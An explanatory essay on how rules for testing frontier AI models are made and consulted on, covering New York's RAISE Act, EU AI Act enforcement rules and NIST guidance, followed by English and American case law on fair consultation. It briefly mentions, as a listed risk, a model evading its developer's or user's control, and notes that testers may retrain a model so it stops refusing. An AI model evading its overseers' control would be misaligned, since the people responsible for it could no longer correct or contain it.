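# Consultation duties in making rules and standards for frontier AI models

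## Who writes the rules for testing frontier AI models, and why they consult

In public rule-making, consultation means inviting people outside the rule-making body to comment on a proposal before the body decides. A person or organisation invited or entitled to comment is called a consultee. Councils consult parents before they close a school, and the committees that write technical standards send their drafts to industry for comment. In the last few years, governments and standards bodies have begun to consult on how to test the most powerful artificial intelligence models.

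A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Developers train general-purpose models on broad data, and the same model can take on many different tasks, such as drafting a contract or searching a company's software for faults. This breadth makes regulation difficult. A model that finds faults for the engineers who will repair them can also find them for a criminal, and its developer cannot tell from the design alone how good it will be at either, so somebody has to test it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. For example, evaluators might give a model a hundred computer-security exercises on an isolated network and count how many it completes.

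### What a rule on evaluation has to settle

Anyone who writes a rule requiring such a test must first decide which models it covers. US lawmakers have based this on the amount of computation used in training. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, and California uses the same figure, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. According to the National Law Review, the count includes any later fine-tuning by the developer, and the heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A compute threshold lets developers work out before training whether the rule will cover their model. But it doesn't measure what the model can do, so a developer who reaches the same capability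 with computation below the threshold is not covered.

The next choice is which capability to test. New York's definition of catastrophic risk covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause more than one billion dollars of property damage. Mondaq's summary lists three routes to that harm: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it commits a cyberattack or the equivalent of a serious crime with no human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user. The European list overlaps with this one but is longer. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that providers of the most advanced models must also address harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A scored exercise is much easier to imagine for hacking than for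 threats to fundamental rights, so the choice of capability partly determines whether a numerical test is possible.

A score also depends on how hard the testers try. They can write better instructions, give the model software tools, let it try again, or retrain it slightly so that it stops refusing. Evaluators call this work elicitation, and it can affect a score more than the difference between two models does. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of completing each exercise on each attempt. If the testers allow one attempt, its expected score is 5 per cent. If they allow fifty attempts and count any success, the same model's expected score is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that all exercises are equally hard, so the real gain is usually smaller.

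European law now addresses part of this problem, testers' access to models. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may demand access to a model's source code and weights (the numbers set during training that make up the model), and this access may include everything that the provider's own employees have. Providers may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can require them to switch off logging so that they cannot watch the test. The article on access does not specify how many attempts testers should make, or how many weeks they should work, before concluding that a capability is absent.

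The rule-maker must also decide what score triggers a duty and what that duty is. Setting the threshold too low holds up harmless models, while setting it too high lets a dangerous one through. New York's legislature avoided choosing a number. Its findings, in the amended text from the New York State Senate, call for due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". Large developers must publish and follow a framework that covers risk assessment, mitigation and deployment decisions. In practice, therefore, the developer sets its own threshold, and the state can penalise it for ignoring that threshold.

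It also matters who runs the test, because the developer knows the model best but has the most to gain from a pass. The European rules let the Commission appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must look at any ownership, management or staff the expert shares with the provider, and at contracts between them over at least the preceding twelve months. It may pick experts from a standing list or directly from its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent specialists according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. A provider may object that an expert lacks independence. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office has already asked model providers about independent external evaluations, among other topics,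 in its first binding requests for information, sent on 29 August 2026.

### The instruments, and how far each one binds

These choices are spread over at least five kinds of instrument, which differ in legal force and in whether anyone has a legal duty to consult before issuing them.

The RAISE Act is a statute, a law made by a legislature. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It binds developers directly, and the state's Attorney General may seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. English and American courts do not in general strike down a statute because the legislature failed to consult. Legislators answer to voters and decide for themselves what hearings to hold. Statutes still matter to consultation because they let other bodies make some of the choices. The New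 York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) includes a section that gives rulemaking authority to a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services.

A regulation is binding law that an executive body makes under a power granted by statute, and duties to consult are strongest for regulations. In the United States the usual procedure is notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments and answers the significant ones in the final rule. New York's financial regulator has sometimes gone a little further. PYMNTS's *New York Seeks Public Comment on Proposed BNPL Regulations* describes how the regulator posted draft lending rules in February 2026 for ten days of early comment, with another 60 days to follow once the formal proposal appeared. It is not yet known whether the new AI office will do the same.

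The European rules on access and experts are also a regulation, which the AI Act itself required the Commission to make. The relevant paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 92* requires a procedure in which a committee of member-state representatives gives its opinion, but does not mention the public. The Commission still opened its draft to public feedback from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The final regulation entered into force on 10 August.

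Guidance, in the strict sense, is a non-binding document in which a body explains how it interprets or will apply the law. New York's Department of Financial Services has issued such guidance under the RAISE Act, telling large developers to file summaries of the risks from their internal use of models within 30 days of the end of each quarter, although the statute lets a developer agree on another reasonable schedule. People also use the word more loosely for official advice on good practice. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced a draft of this looser kind. The draft gives voluntary advice on how to choose a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks), run it and report the result. American agencies can usually issue such documents without notice and comment, but NIST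 gave the public 60 days to comment, to 31 March 2026, and asked when tests of this type are less useful than other kinds of evaluation.

A code of practice is more closely tied to the law. Under the EU AI Act, model providers may voluntarily use one to show that they meet their legal duties. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the code for general-purpose models, while Meta did not sign. A company that doesn't sign still has the same legal duties but must prove compliance another way, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine it for breaches. The code's drafters took comments on successive versions, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* followed a review of feedback on the second.

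The last kind is the technical standard, which sets out an agreed method or requirement and is usually written by a private or semi-public body. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work but does not prescribe a capability test or a passing score. A standard binds nobody until a law or contract refers to it, but that reference can give it great weight. If the Commission requests a European standard and publishes its reference, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with EU law. The duty to consult comes mainly from the standards body's own procedures, which include a public enquiry, when national standards bodies open a draft to comment.

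In these examples, the rules with the most legal force are not always the ones that matter most in practice. The statute fixes the compute threshold, and the regulation fixes access and the choice of experts. The choice of benchmarks and the way testers run them can decide whether a model passes, yet these have so far appeared in a voluntary document on which nobody was obliged to consult. English law partly remedies this, because a duty to consult can arise from a promise or an established practice as well as from a statute, although judges recognise no general duty to consult everyone whom a measure may affect. A regulator that has consulted on every earlier version of its testing guidance may therefore have to consult on the next one.

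### What consultation is for

The fullest English answer to why a body should consult, even on something as technical as a test score, comes from the UK Supreme Court's decision in *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014). The court held that a London council's consultation on council tax relief was unlawful, and Lord Wilson gave three purposes for consulting. Consultation tends to produce better decisions, because the decision-maker receives the relevant information and has it properly tested. It spares the people affected a sense of injustice. It also reflects "the democratic principle at the heart of our society".

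Suppose a regulator proposes that no developer may release a model that completes 60 per cent of a set of hacking exercises until it has added safeguards. The regulator gave existing models one attempt at each exercise, and the best of them scored 5 per cent. A security firm replies that real attackers do not stop after one attempt, and that the same model might well reach 60 per cent with fifty. The regulator did not know this and can now change the test, which serves the first purpose of consultation. The second purpose is served when a developer whose next model is likely to score 62 per cent, and who therefore faces months of delay, can comment before the threshold is fixed, even though it may fail to change it. The third purpose concerns people who have no model to release, such as the managers of a hospital whose computers an attacker might disable. Testing cannot determine how much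 risk they should bear so that others can have a useful product sooner, and they have as good a claim as the developer to be heard on that question.

Lord Reed reached the same result as Lord Wilson but put less weight on fairness as a purpose of consultation. He thought the council's duty existed to secure public participation in a decision that affected all its residents, and that people could not take part meaningfully without an outline of the realistic alternatives and the main reasons for the council's choice. If the main purpose is fairness to those with most at stake, a regulator writing a model test might satisfy it by talking to a handful of developers, who need little explained to them. To secure participation, the regulator would have to explain more, because the hospital managers have probably never seen a benchmark.

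Consultation concerns a rule that will apply to everybody, and both of its purposes differ from that of a hearing, which protects a single company that a regulator has accused of a breach. Under the European regulation, for example, a provider has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings against it.

### Four questions and the evidence for answering them

English courts judge a consultation by four requirements called the Gunning principles, after the 1985 school-closure case in which the barrister Stephen Sedley proposed them. The UK Supreme Court endorsed them in *Moseley*. American and European judges use other tests, but the four requirements can be restated as plain questions about any consultation on a model test.

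A consultation should meet four requirements. It should take place while the proposal is still at a formative stage, when the body can be persuaded to change or drop it. Consultees should be told enough about the proposal, and why the body favours it, to make an intelligent response, which is awkward if publishing the test questions would spoil the test. They should also have time to study the proposal and reply. Finally, the body should give the replies conscientious consideration, which means weighing their substance with an open mind before it decides, though it does not have to agree with them.

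Judgments and legal texts are the best evidence of what the law requires, but poor evidence of how bodies usually behave, because only disputed cases reach a court. A ruling that a consultation was lawful also does not establish that it improved the decision. Lord Reed warned against a mechanistic approach because the content of a duty to consult varies greatly from one statute to another, so applying a ruling on council tax to a test of hacking ability is an argument by analogy. Procedural rules, such as those of standards bodies, show what an organisation has promised to do with comments, but not whether it does so.

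Researchers who compare many rules statistically can find out what single cases cannot show, such as who tends to comment and how often the final text moves in the direction commenters wanted. They have more trouble showing that the comments caused the changes, and a pattern from one field of regulation may not hold in another.

Records of actual consultations are the most direct evidence, but they also need careful reading. The Commission's draft regulation gave providers at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings, as CMS reported in March 2026, and the final text gives them 21. The two texts show that the period changed but not why. Someone may have asked for the extra week, or officials may have decided on it themselves. Outsiders often cannot check, because they never see the comments. NIST, for example, told commenters on its benchmark draft that it did not plan to publish their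 comments.

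## English judgments on what makes a consultation fair

Judges have made most of English consultation law. A person who is affected by a public body's decision and thinks the body consulted unfairly can ask the High Court for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether the body acted lawfully but does not assess the merits of its policy. The claimant first needs the court's permission, which requires an arguable case with a realistic prospect of success. The leading judgments concern schools, benefits, medicines and nuclear power.

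### When a body has to consult

English public bodies have no general duty to consult. A duty can come from a statute, or from a promise or consistent past practice that creates a legitimate expectation, which the courts will protect. In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Eveleigh and Others*, the Court of Appeal judge Laing (2023) said a duty can also arise when it would be conspicuously unfair for the body to go ahead without consulting.

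This third source is narrow. Lord Reed said in *Moseley*, the council tax case, that the common law usually imposes a duty to consult only where the authority has created a legitimate expectation. In *Eveleigh*, the High Court judge saw nothing conspicuously unfair in publishing a national disability strategy without full consultation, because the strategy did not immediately change any law or detailed policy.

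*Coughlan* (2001) is the usual authority on consultations that a body chooses to hold without a duty to do so. A health authority had promised patients with serious chronic conditions a "home for life" in a small National Health Service (NHS) unit, and had also promised to consult them before closing it. Lord Woolf said in the Court of Appeal that anyone who consults must do so properly, whether or not the law required the consultation. This makes sense because people reply believing they may persuade someone, and they seldom know whether a statute requires the consultation.

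Lord Woolf's statement has a weaker legal footing than its frequent repetition suggests. The parties in *Coughlan* agreed on the point, so nobody argued it. In *Eveleigh* the government asked the Court of Appeal to hold that a voluntary consultation need only be rational, a much looser standard. The judges declined to decide. Laing accepted that the argument that no binding ruling existed had force, but found it hard to see why the four requirements, or something equivalent, should not apply. Lady Justice Macur tended to agree with her, while Lord Justice Bean thought it "far from obvious" that the same rules should govern both kinds of consultation. A regulator that consults voluntarily, for example on guidance about benchmarks, would be unwise to rely on the looser standard.

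The court decided that the requirements apply only to a specific proposal. In January 2021 the government's Disability Unit published a survey on a web page called the Consultation Hub and said the answers would inform a forthcoming strategy. The survey had 113 questions, most of them multiple choice, and four boxes for comments. About 14,000 people responded. The claimants objected that they could not comment on a strategy without being told what was in it, and the High Court agreed and declared the strategy unlawful.

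The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling. Laing reasoned that the four requirements apply only when a public body proposes a specific decision that is likely to have a direct and usually adverse effect on a person or a defined group. The body must also know its proposal well enough to explain it. When the survey opened, the government had no draft strategy, so it had nothing to disclose. Calling the exercise a consultation made no difference, because the test depends on the substance of the exercise.

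### The school closures behind the four requirements

In *Gunning* (1985), the education authority in Brent, north-west London, planned to close four schools and merge them with others. The authority sent parents a brief document with very little information about costs. Most parents received it on 4 or 5 June and had to reply by 15 June. The authority's education committee called the consultation wholly inadequate and recommended looking at alternatives, but on 12 July the authority adopted proposals that differed from the ones parents had seen.

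No statute gave the parents a right to be consulted, but Mr Justice Hodgson held that they had a legitimate expectation of being consulted. He found the document inadequate and misleading and the consultation period unreasonably short, and held that the authority should have consulted again on its altered proposals. He did not expressly adopt the four requirements proposed by the parents' barrister, though they plainly influenced his reasoning. They became law when the Court of Appeal adopted them in *Coughlan*.

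### The formative stage

According to Laing, a body must consult before it has made up its mind, while the proposal is still open to influence, but only once the proposal has "crystallised sufficiently" for the body to say what it may decide and why.

In *Greenpeace* (2007), the government had consulted too early on its decision to support new nuclear power stations. In 2003 ministers had promised "the fullest public consultation" before any decision to build them. In January 2006 they published a paper with general questions about energy policy, and that July they announced that new nuclear stations should have a role. Mr Justice Sullivan declared the decision unlawful. He held that the paper was adequate as an issues paper, which maps out a subject, but not as consultation on whether to build. Substantive information on costs and waste disposal appeared only after the consultation had closed,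 so nobody could respond to it.

*Greenpeace* and *Eveleigh* are consistent. An AI regulator need not meet the four requirements when it asks the public how to measure a model's hacking ability. If it later proposes requiring developers to pass a particular test before release, and has a duty to consult them, it can't rely on the answers to its earlier, vaguer questions to meet that duty.

A body may have a preferred option when it consults. Lord Wilson took this for granted in *Moseley*, where the argument was about what else the council should have mentioned. The law forbids predetermination, which means closing one's mind before hearing the replies. Predetermination is hard to prove, since officials rarely write it down and a list of options can conceal it. Internal emails revealed in *Clifford*, a 2025 case about disability benefits, recorded a minister's view that the consultation should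 include the harshest version of one change. If the plans were unpopular, the government could then choose a milder version and appear to have listened. The claimant did not rely on the first requirement, so the judge did not rule on whether this amounted to a closed mind.

### What reasons the body must give

The usual test for the second requirement also comes from *Coughlan*. The body must tell interested people clearly what the proposal is and "exactly why it is under positive consideration", with enough information for an intelligent response. Lord Woolf added that, because consultation is not litigation, the body need not publish every submission it receives or, unless a statute requires it, all the advice it has had. The trial judge had found that the health authority failed all four requirements. The Court of Appeal thought the consultation was open to criticism but found no significant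 failure to comply. The authority still lost because it had broken its promise of a home for life.

Rejected alternatives are a frequent source of dispute. In *Moseley*, Haringey council had lost part of its government funding for council tax relief. It proposed to pass the shortfall on to working-age residents who received the relief, so that even the poorest would pay around 20 per cent of their bills. The proposal affected about 36,000 households, according to *R (Moseley) v LB Haringey* (Broach, 2014), a commentary by a barrister who had acted for an earlier claimant in the case. The council could have raised council tax for wealthier residents or drawn on its reserves, and its officers had considered both. But the consultation document presented the cut in relief as inevitable, even though 58 per cent of English local authorities had found another way to cover their shortfalls.

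The council argued that the alternatives were obvious. Lord Wilson answered that even if residents could guess what the alternatives were, they could not guess why the council had rejected them. A brief mention of each, with the reason, would have been enough. The Supreme Court did not require this in every consultation. Lord Reed thought that where the statute does not settle the matter, the consulting body must mention rejected options only if consultees need them to express meaningful views. About three weeks before the Supreme Court's judgment, in a case about the London Metal Exchange, Lady Justice Arden had said that a body generally need not provide information about proposals it is not making. Broach reads Lord Wilson's judgment more strictly, as requiring the body to give at least the gist of every potential option in most cases.

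What a body must disclose also depends on the evidence it relies on. *Law Society v Lord Chancellor* (2018) concerned the fees the state pays defence solicitors in criminal cases. These fees rise with the number of pages of prosecution evidence, up to a maximum. The Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for legal aid, cut that maximum from 10,000 pages to 6,000. He relied on an official analysis that attributed rising costs to an earlier court ruling on what counted as a page. Consultees saw the conclusion but not the analysis, and the litigation revealed serious flaws in it. The High Court held that withholding the analysis had made the consultation unfair, and quashed the decision.

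*Eisai v NICE* (2008) went further, because the consultees there had already received a great deal of information. The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments are worth their cost, used an economic model in a spreadsheet to assess drugs for Alzheimer's disease. It gave Eisai, which made one of the drugs, a version that the company could read but not run. Eisai wanted to change the assumptions and see how far the estimated cost-effectiveness moved, which is the ordinary way to test whether a model's result is robust. The Court of Appeal overturned the High Court on this point and held that fairness required NICE to release the executable version. NICE's general openness made this one refusal harder to justify.

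These cases do not oblige a body to commission new analysis before it consults. In *Clifford v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, the High Court judge Calver (2025) rejected a complaint that the government had failed to publish estimates of the effect of its benefit changes. The consultation offered several options on each of five criteria, and modelling every combination would have been a very large task. At that stage the department had rough financial estimates for only one combination. The distinction between evidence a body has and evidence it would have to produce is not perfectly clear in this case, because the department had also audited two samples of about 300 cases each and not disclosed the results. Calver noted this but did not treat it as a separate breach.

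He also quoted a 2019 case brought by makers of electronic collars, in which Mr Justice Morris summarised what judges consider when a body has withheld information from consultees. They consider how important the information was to the case for the proposal and to the final decision, how serious the proposal's effects might be, and whether consultees lost the chance to make a point that would have mattered. They also give some weight to any good reason the body had for withholding the information, but such a reason is not decisive.

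### Enough time, and the true reasons

No English judgment sets a minimum number of weeks for a consultation. According to a 1986 ruling that Calver cited, sufficient time need not be ample but must be enough for the consultation to serve its purpose. *Clifford* shows that a court may examine closely whether the time was sufficient, and that a hurried timetable can also damage the explanation given to consultees.

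In September 2023 the Department for Work and Pensions proposed to tighten the test that decides which disabled people need not prepare for work. Anyone who no longer qualified would lose about £390 a month and could have to do work-related activity or face sanctions. The consultation lasted just under eight weeks. The department mentioned the £390 payment in an annex to the main paper but never said plainly that people would lose it. In a simplified version for readers including people with learning disabilities, it said that the government was not going to take money away from them if they did not get ready for work.

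The stated purpose was to help people into work, but Calver found from internal documents that cutting spending was at least an equal motive. Ministers wanted to count the savings in the budget statement of 22 November 2023, although they did not plan to change the rules before 2025. The department later estimated that 457,000 people would face lower benefits or stricter conditions, and that about 15,000 more people would find work as a result.

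The officials wrote in internal emails that an autumn announcement would not comply with the *Gunning* requirements and that they needed until spring 2024 to consult properly. Calver did not treat their opinion as decisive, but he gave it weight because they were well placed to judge how long this consultation needed. Disability charities also said at the time that they could not reach their members in eight weeks, and many of the same people were already answering another government consultation on disability. He added that consultees needed more time to take advice because the documents were misleading.

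The claimant succeeded on three points: the department had not explained the proposals adequately, had not been candid about its reasons and had not allowed enough time. Calver held that any one of them would have made this consultation unlawful. When the department objected that nobody had shown they were misled, Calver answered that people who wrongly believe a proposal will help them may see no need to reply, so nobody discovers the misunderstanding. A low number of replies or complaints is therefore weak evidence that people understood the proposals.

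Eight weeks might be enough for a different audience, since a company with in-house lawyers can respond faster than a charity that has to organise accessible meetings. The department's officials pointed to earlier benefit consultations of about that length. The courts also take account of what consultees already know, so a body may explain less to specialists. A rule on model testing would have both kinds of consultee, and a claimant need only show unfairness to one group.

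### Weighing the replies

The fourth requirement, conscientious consideration, depends on what decision-makers were thinking, which judges have to infer from documents. In *NAHT v Ofsted*, Saini (2025) had to decide whether headteachers had an arguable case that Ofsted, England's schools inspectorate, had never been open to persuasion.

Ofsted used to give schools one-word verdicts. After a headteacher took her own life following an inspection, it reviewed its methods, and in February 2025 it consulted on report cards that would grade several areas of a school's work on a five-point scale. The National Association of Head Teachers (NAHT) wanted written reports with no grades. Its general secretary gave evidence that in late 2024, before the consultation opened, Ofsted had told the union it would not consider that option. The union's barrister said nobody had contradicted this evidence.

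Saini noted that the witness had not named the person who said this, and he based his account of the facts mainly on what Ofsted had published. Its consultation paper described the five-point scale as a proposal, listed five other scales with reasons for thinking them less effective, and asked for views on them and for further ideas. Ofsted received more than 6,500 responses and delayed its final report from July to September 2025 so that staff could consider them. It reduced the number of areas to be graded and renamed the grades. Ofsted also explained in the report that it had rejected reports without grades because parents wanted to compare schools at a glance and written accounts alone would not let them.

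The judge refused permission on all six grounds. The union also lost in the Court of Appeal, according to Schools Week's *NAHT loses appeal against Ofsted judicial review refusal*. Ofsted changed several details but kept the scale, which the union most wanted to remove. The fourth requirement allowed this because it obliges a body to weigh an objection, not to accept it. Local Government Lawyer's *High Court refuses permission for judicial review over new regime* (2025) quotes Saini's view that the merits of the grading system "are not matters for this court".

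Saini also said that the first and fourth requirements are "interrelated", because without a specific proposal people's representations would have no focus (quoted in Goudie 2025, *Consultation*). A body therefore needs to favour a specific proposal and still be willing to give it up. In practice the same evidence bears on both requirements, because a body that answers the main objections and changes its plans where they persuade it gives a court reason to think that its mind was open at the start.

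### Thresholds that the regulator kept to itself

*Bloomsbury Institute Ltd v The Office for Students* (Bean, 2020) is the closest of these cases to a rule on model testing, because it concerned pass marks. The Office for Students registers universities and colleges in England. Bloomsbury was a private college with about 2,000 students, many from poor families, who could not ordinarily get student loans unless the college was registered. One condition of registration was that a college must secure successful outcomes for all its students.

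The regulator consulted on its general framework, as statute required. The published framework said it set no numerical performance targets. Three months later, one of the regulator's directors produced confidential staff guidance that contained numerical thresholds. For example, a result was "of significant concern" if 75 per cent or fewer of a college's full-time first-degree students went on from first year to second. Staff then applied a second threshold, based on how many students belonged to demographic groups with poor results, and finally considered the college's circumstances. Bloomsbury failed this assessment and faced closure.

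The High Court sided with the regulator, reasoning that Parliament had not required consultation on every detail of the assessment and that the thresholds were only a first stage that staff could depart from. The regulator also argued that a college which knew the thresholds might drop its weaker courses to pass. The Court of Appeal allowed the college's appeal and quashed the refusal to register it, in a short decision that preceded the full judgment (Bean, Males and Simler, 2020, *Bloomsbury Institute Limited v The Office for Students*). The law firm Mills & Reeve's *Bloomsbury Institute v Office for Students* (2021) explains that the judges regarded the thresholds as policy, not operational detail, so the director had no authority to set them herself. According to FE Week's *Office for Students loses court case over refusing provider admission*, the court also held that the regulator should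 have published and consulted on its method.

An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake by consulting on the principle that dangerous models need safeguards, then choosing the failing score later in an internal document. The analogy is limited because the duties to consult in *Bloomsbury* came from a particular statute and the regulator had publicly disclaimed numerical targets. The case also concerned the pass mark and the method of assessment, and did not decide whether a regulator must publish test questions that would become useless once public.

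### When the proposal changes

English courts require a body to consult again only when it has changed its proposal enough, because a body that listens will often make changes, and requiring another round for each one would discourage it from listening. In *Gunning*, Hodgson referred to proposals that differed materially from those the parents had seen. In a 2002 case about hospital services in East Kent, Mr Justice Silber set a higher threshold, asking whether there was a fundamental difference between the proposal consulted on and the one the body wanted to adopt.

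New information does not automatically require a public body to reopen a consultation either. The Court of Appeal held in *Coughlan* that the health authority did not have to consult Miss Coughlan about material that other people had submitted during the consultation. While Haringey was consulting, the government announced a temporary grant for councils whose relief schemes met certain criteria. The council did not tell residents about the grant, and Lord Wilson held that this was lawful, even though he condemned the council's failure to mention alternatives.

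Suppose a regulator proposes a test of hacking ability with a threshold of 60 per cent and, after reading the replies, adopts 55 per cent. It would probably not have to consult again. If it kept the threshold but replaced the exercises with a test of help with biological weapons, it almost certainly would, since the replies would concern a capability that the rule no longer covered. A change from one attempt per exercise to fifty is a harder case. It could turn most passes into failures, even though it looks like a technical adjustment, and a court would probably consider that effect.

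### What a court can order

A judge who finds a consultation unlawful can quash the decision that followed, so that it has no legal effect, or can just declare that the body acted unlawfully. The courts quashed the decisions in *Law Society* and *Bloomsbury*, and made declarations in *Clifford* and *Moseley*. In *Moseley*, the Supreme Court declined to order the council to consult again because it thought this would be disproportionate.

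A claimant who wins a consultation case gets a fair procedure, and sometimes a delay, but no assurance of a different result. After its clear defeat in *Greenpeace*, the government ran a new consultation and in January 2008 again decided in favour of nuclear power.

Since 2015 a statute has also required the High Court to refuse a remedy if it appears "highly likely" that the outcome for the claimant would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct, unless there is an exceptional public interest in granting one. "Highly likely" is a stricter test than "probably". The test is awkward to apply to a consultation because the judge has to estimate what people would have said in a fair process and whether it would have persuaded anyone. Where a body has concealed its main reason, as in *Clifford*, the replies it received are a poor guide to what people would have said if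 they had known that reason.

A claimant can also ask for an interim injunction to stop a new rule from taking effect before the full hearing. In *NAHT* the judge said he would have refused one even if the union's case had been arguable. The new inspections were due to begin within days and covered nurseries and colleges as well as schools, so an injunction would have affected many institutions the union did not represent.

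### Whether the test is too elastic

An official planning a consultation might fairly complain that nobody can tell beforehand what fairness will require. Lord Wilson called fairness "a protean concept", and experienced judges have repeatedly disagreed about whether the same consultation was fair. In *Coughlan* the first judge found that the authority had failed every requirement, but the Court of Appeal found no significant failure. In *Moseley* the claimant lost in two courts before she won in the third. The higher court also reversed the lower one in *Eisai*, *Bloomsbury* and *Eveleigh*.

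Such uncertainty encourages defensive paperwork. A nervous body may list every option it considered and attach every report, making the document too long for ordinary people to use. In the London Metal Exchange case, Arden warned against "cumbrous and potentially self-defeating consultation exercises", and Bean said in *Eveleigh* that applying the four requirements to a general survey would be "an unwarranted judicialisation of public life".

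The courts' main principle is that a consultation can be imperfect and still lawful. It must be so unfair as to be unlawful, and in a 2011 case Sullivan, by then an appeal judge, said that a court reaching that conclusion would usually have found that something had gone "clearly and radically wrong". Broach points out that the Supreme Court did not repeat this phrase in *Moseley*, and he thinks the test there was simply whether the body did what fairness required. But Calver applied the older formula in 2025 and called it a "substantial hurdle".

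The high threshold for finding a consultation unfair protects most consultations from being struck down. The decided cases are more useful to an official who wants to know in advance whether a document would be found unfair. In several of them, the body lost because it had hidden or misdescribed something important that it already knew, which more paperwork alone would not have fixed. Haringey needed a few sentences about the options it had rejected, and the Department for Work and Pensions needed one sentence telling people that they could lose £390 a month.

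## American statutes and judgments on notice and comment

American federal courts start from a statute, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, whereas English judges built up their rules case by case. The main provision is section 553, which lists the steps an agency must take before it makes a regulation. The section is short, so judges have had to work out what its phrases require. Many of the leading rulings come from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears a large share of the challenges to federal regulations.

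An American agency's duty to consult depends on the kind of document it wants to issue, not on whether it has promised to consult or has done so before. A binding regulation requires notice and comment unless an exemption applies.

### The steps of section 553

The agency first publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. In it, the agency must identify the legal power it is using, explain how people can take part, and give either the substance of the proposed rule or a description of the subjects and issues involved. Since 2023 it has also had to include a link to a plain-language summary of no more than 100 words. Read literally, the section would let an agency describe the issues without drafting a rule, much as the British government did in the paper that failed in *Greenpeace*. American agencies normally publish the full draft text, partly because a vague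 notice is easy to challenge.

Under the U.S. Code, the agency must then let "interested persons" submit "written data, views, or arguments". Anyone may comment, including foreign companies and people the rule would not affect. The agency can also hold a hearing but usually doesn't have to.

After considering the comments, the agency issues the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. This statement is usually long, and for a major rule may run to hundreds of pages, because judges look there for the agency's reasons and its answers to objections. The rule normally can't take effect until at least 30 days after publication. To amend or repeal the rule later, the agency must go through the same steps again, as Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) explain in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, a paper from Harvard's Environmental and Energy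 Law Program.

Section 553 sets no minimum comment period. The 30 days it requires before a rule takes effect, sometimes mistaken for a comment period, come after the agency has decided. The usual 60 days comes from executive orders by President Clinton in 1993 and President Obama in 2011, which advised agencies to keep most proposals open for at least that long. That year the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended at least 60 days for significant rules and 30 for others.

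An executive order of this kind doesn't give commenters a right to sue, so anyone challenging a short comment period has to argue that it denied people a real opportunity to participate. The D.C. Circuit remarked in 2019 that 30 days is generally the shortest adequate period for a substantial change, but in 1988 it had upheld a 15-day period for a rule on the fees that nuclear plants pay their regulator. An American agency therefore has a customary period to follow, which an English one lacks, though a court may accept a shorter one.

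### How closed a mind has to be

In 1978 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed restrictions on television advertising to children. Its chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had already criticised such advertising in speeches and interviews, so trade associations asked a court to remove him from the proceeding. The district judge agreed, applying the standard for officials who decide a case against a particular company. In *Association of National Advertisers v FTC* (1979), the D.C. Circuit reversed. It held that a court should disqualify an official from rule-making only on clear and convincing evidence of an "unalterably closed mind" on matters critical to the outcome.

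The court reasoned that people who make policy need to discuss it in public and will often have views before a proceeding starts. Without such views, agencies could hardly choose what to regulate. The standard is very hard to meet, because an official who has called for a rule for years can still claim to be persuadable. The American test concerns one official's state of mind, whereas English judges examine the whole consultation for signs that the result was fixed.

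The Supreme Court narrowed the enquiry further in *Little Sisters of the Poor v Pennsylvania* (2020). The government had exempted some religious employers from covering contraception in their health insurance. It put the exemptions into force before taking comments, then issued final rules that were almost the same. A lower court had struck the rules down partly because the agencies had not shown an open mind. The Supreme Court refused to apply that test because section 553 does not require an open mind. It found that the agencies had completed the steps the section lists.

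A developer that suspected a regulator of choosing a hacking test before asking for comments would therefore have a weak case on that ground alone. Its case would be stronger if the regulator had failed to answer a serious objection.

### Data the agency relied on

Section 553 requires notice of the proposed rule but does not mention the evidence behind it. In *Portland Cement Association v Ruckelshaus* (1973), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had set limits on dust from new cement plants. It relied on tests at existing plants but disclosed the details of its methods only after issuing the limits. Manufacturers then found what they considered serious faults in the tests. The D.C. Circuit sent the rule back, holding that an agency may not base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knows.

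The same court applied the principle to redacted studies in *American Radio Relay League v FCC* (2008). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had made rules for companies that carried internet signals along electric power lines, and amateur radio operators feared interference. The FCC released five studies by its own staff with passages blacked out, saying it had not relied on those passages. The visible parts suggested that the hidden ones might qualify the findings. The court held that an agency that relies on a study can't choose which parts the public may examine, and ordered the FCC to release the full studies for comment.

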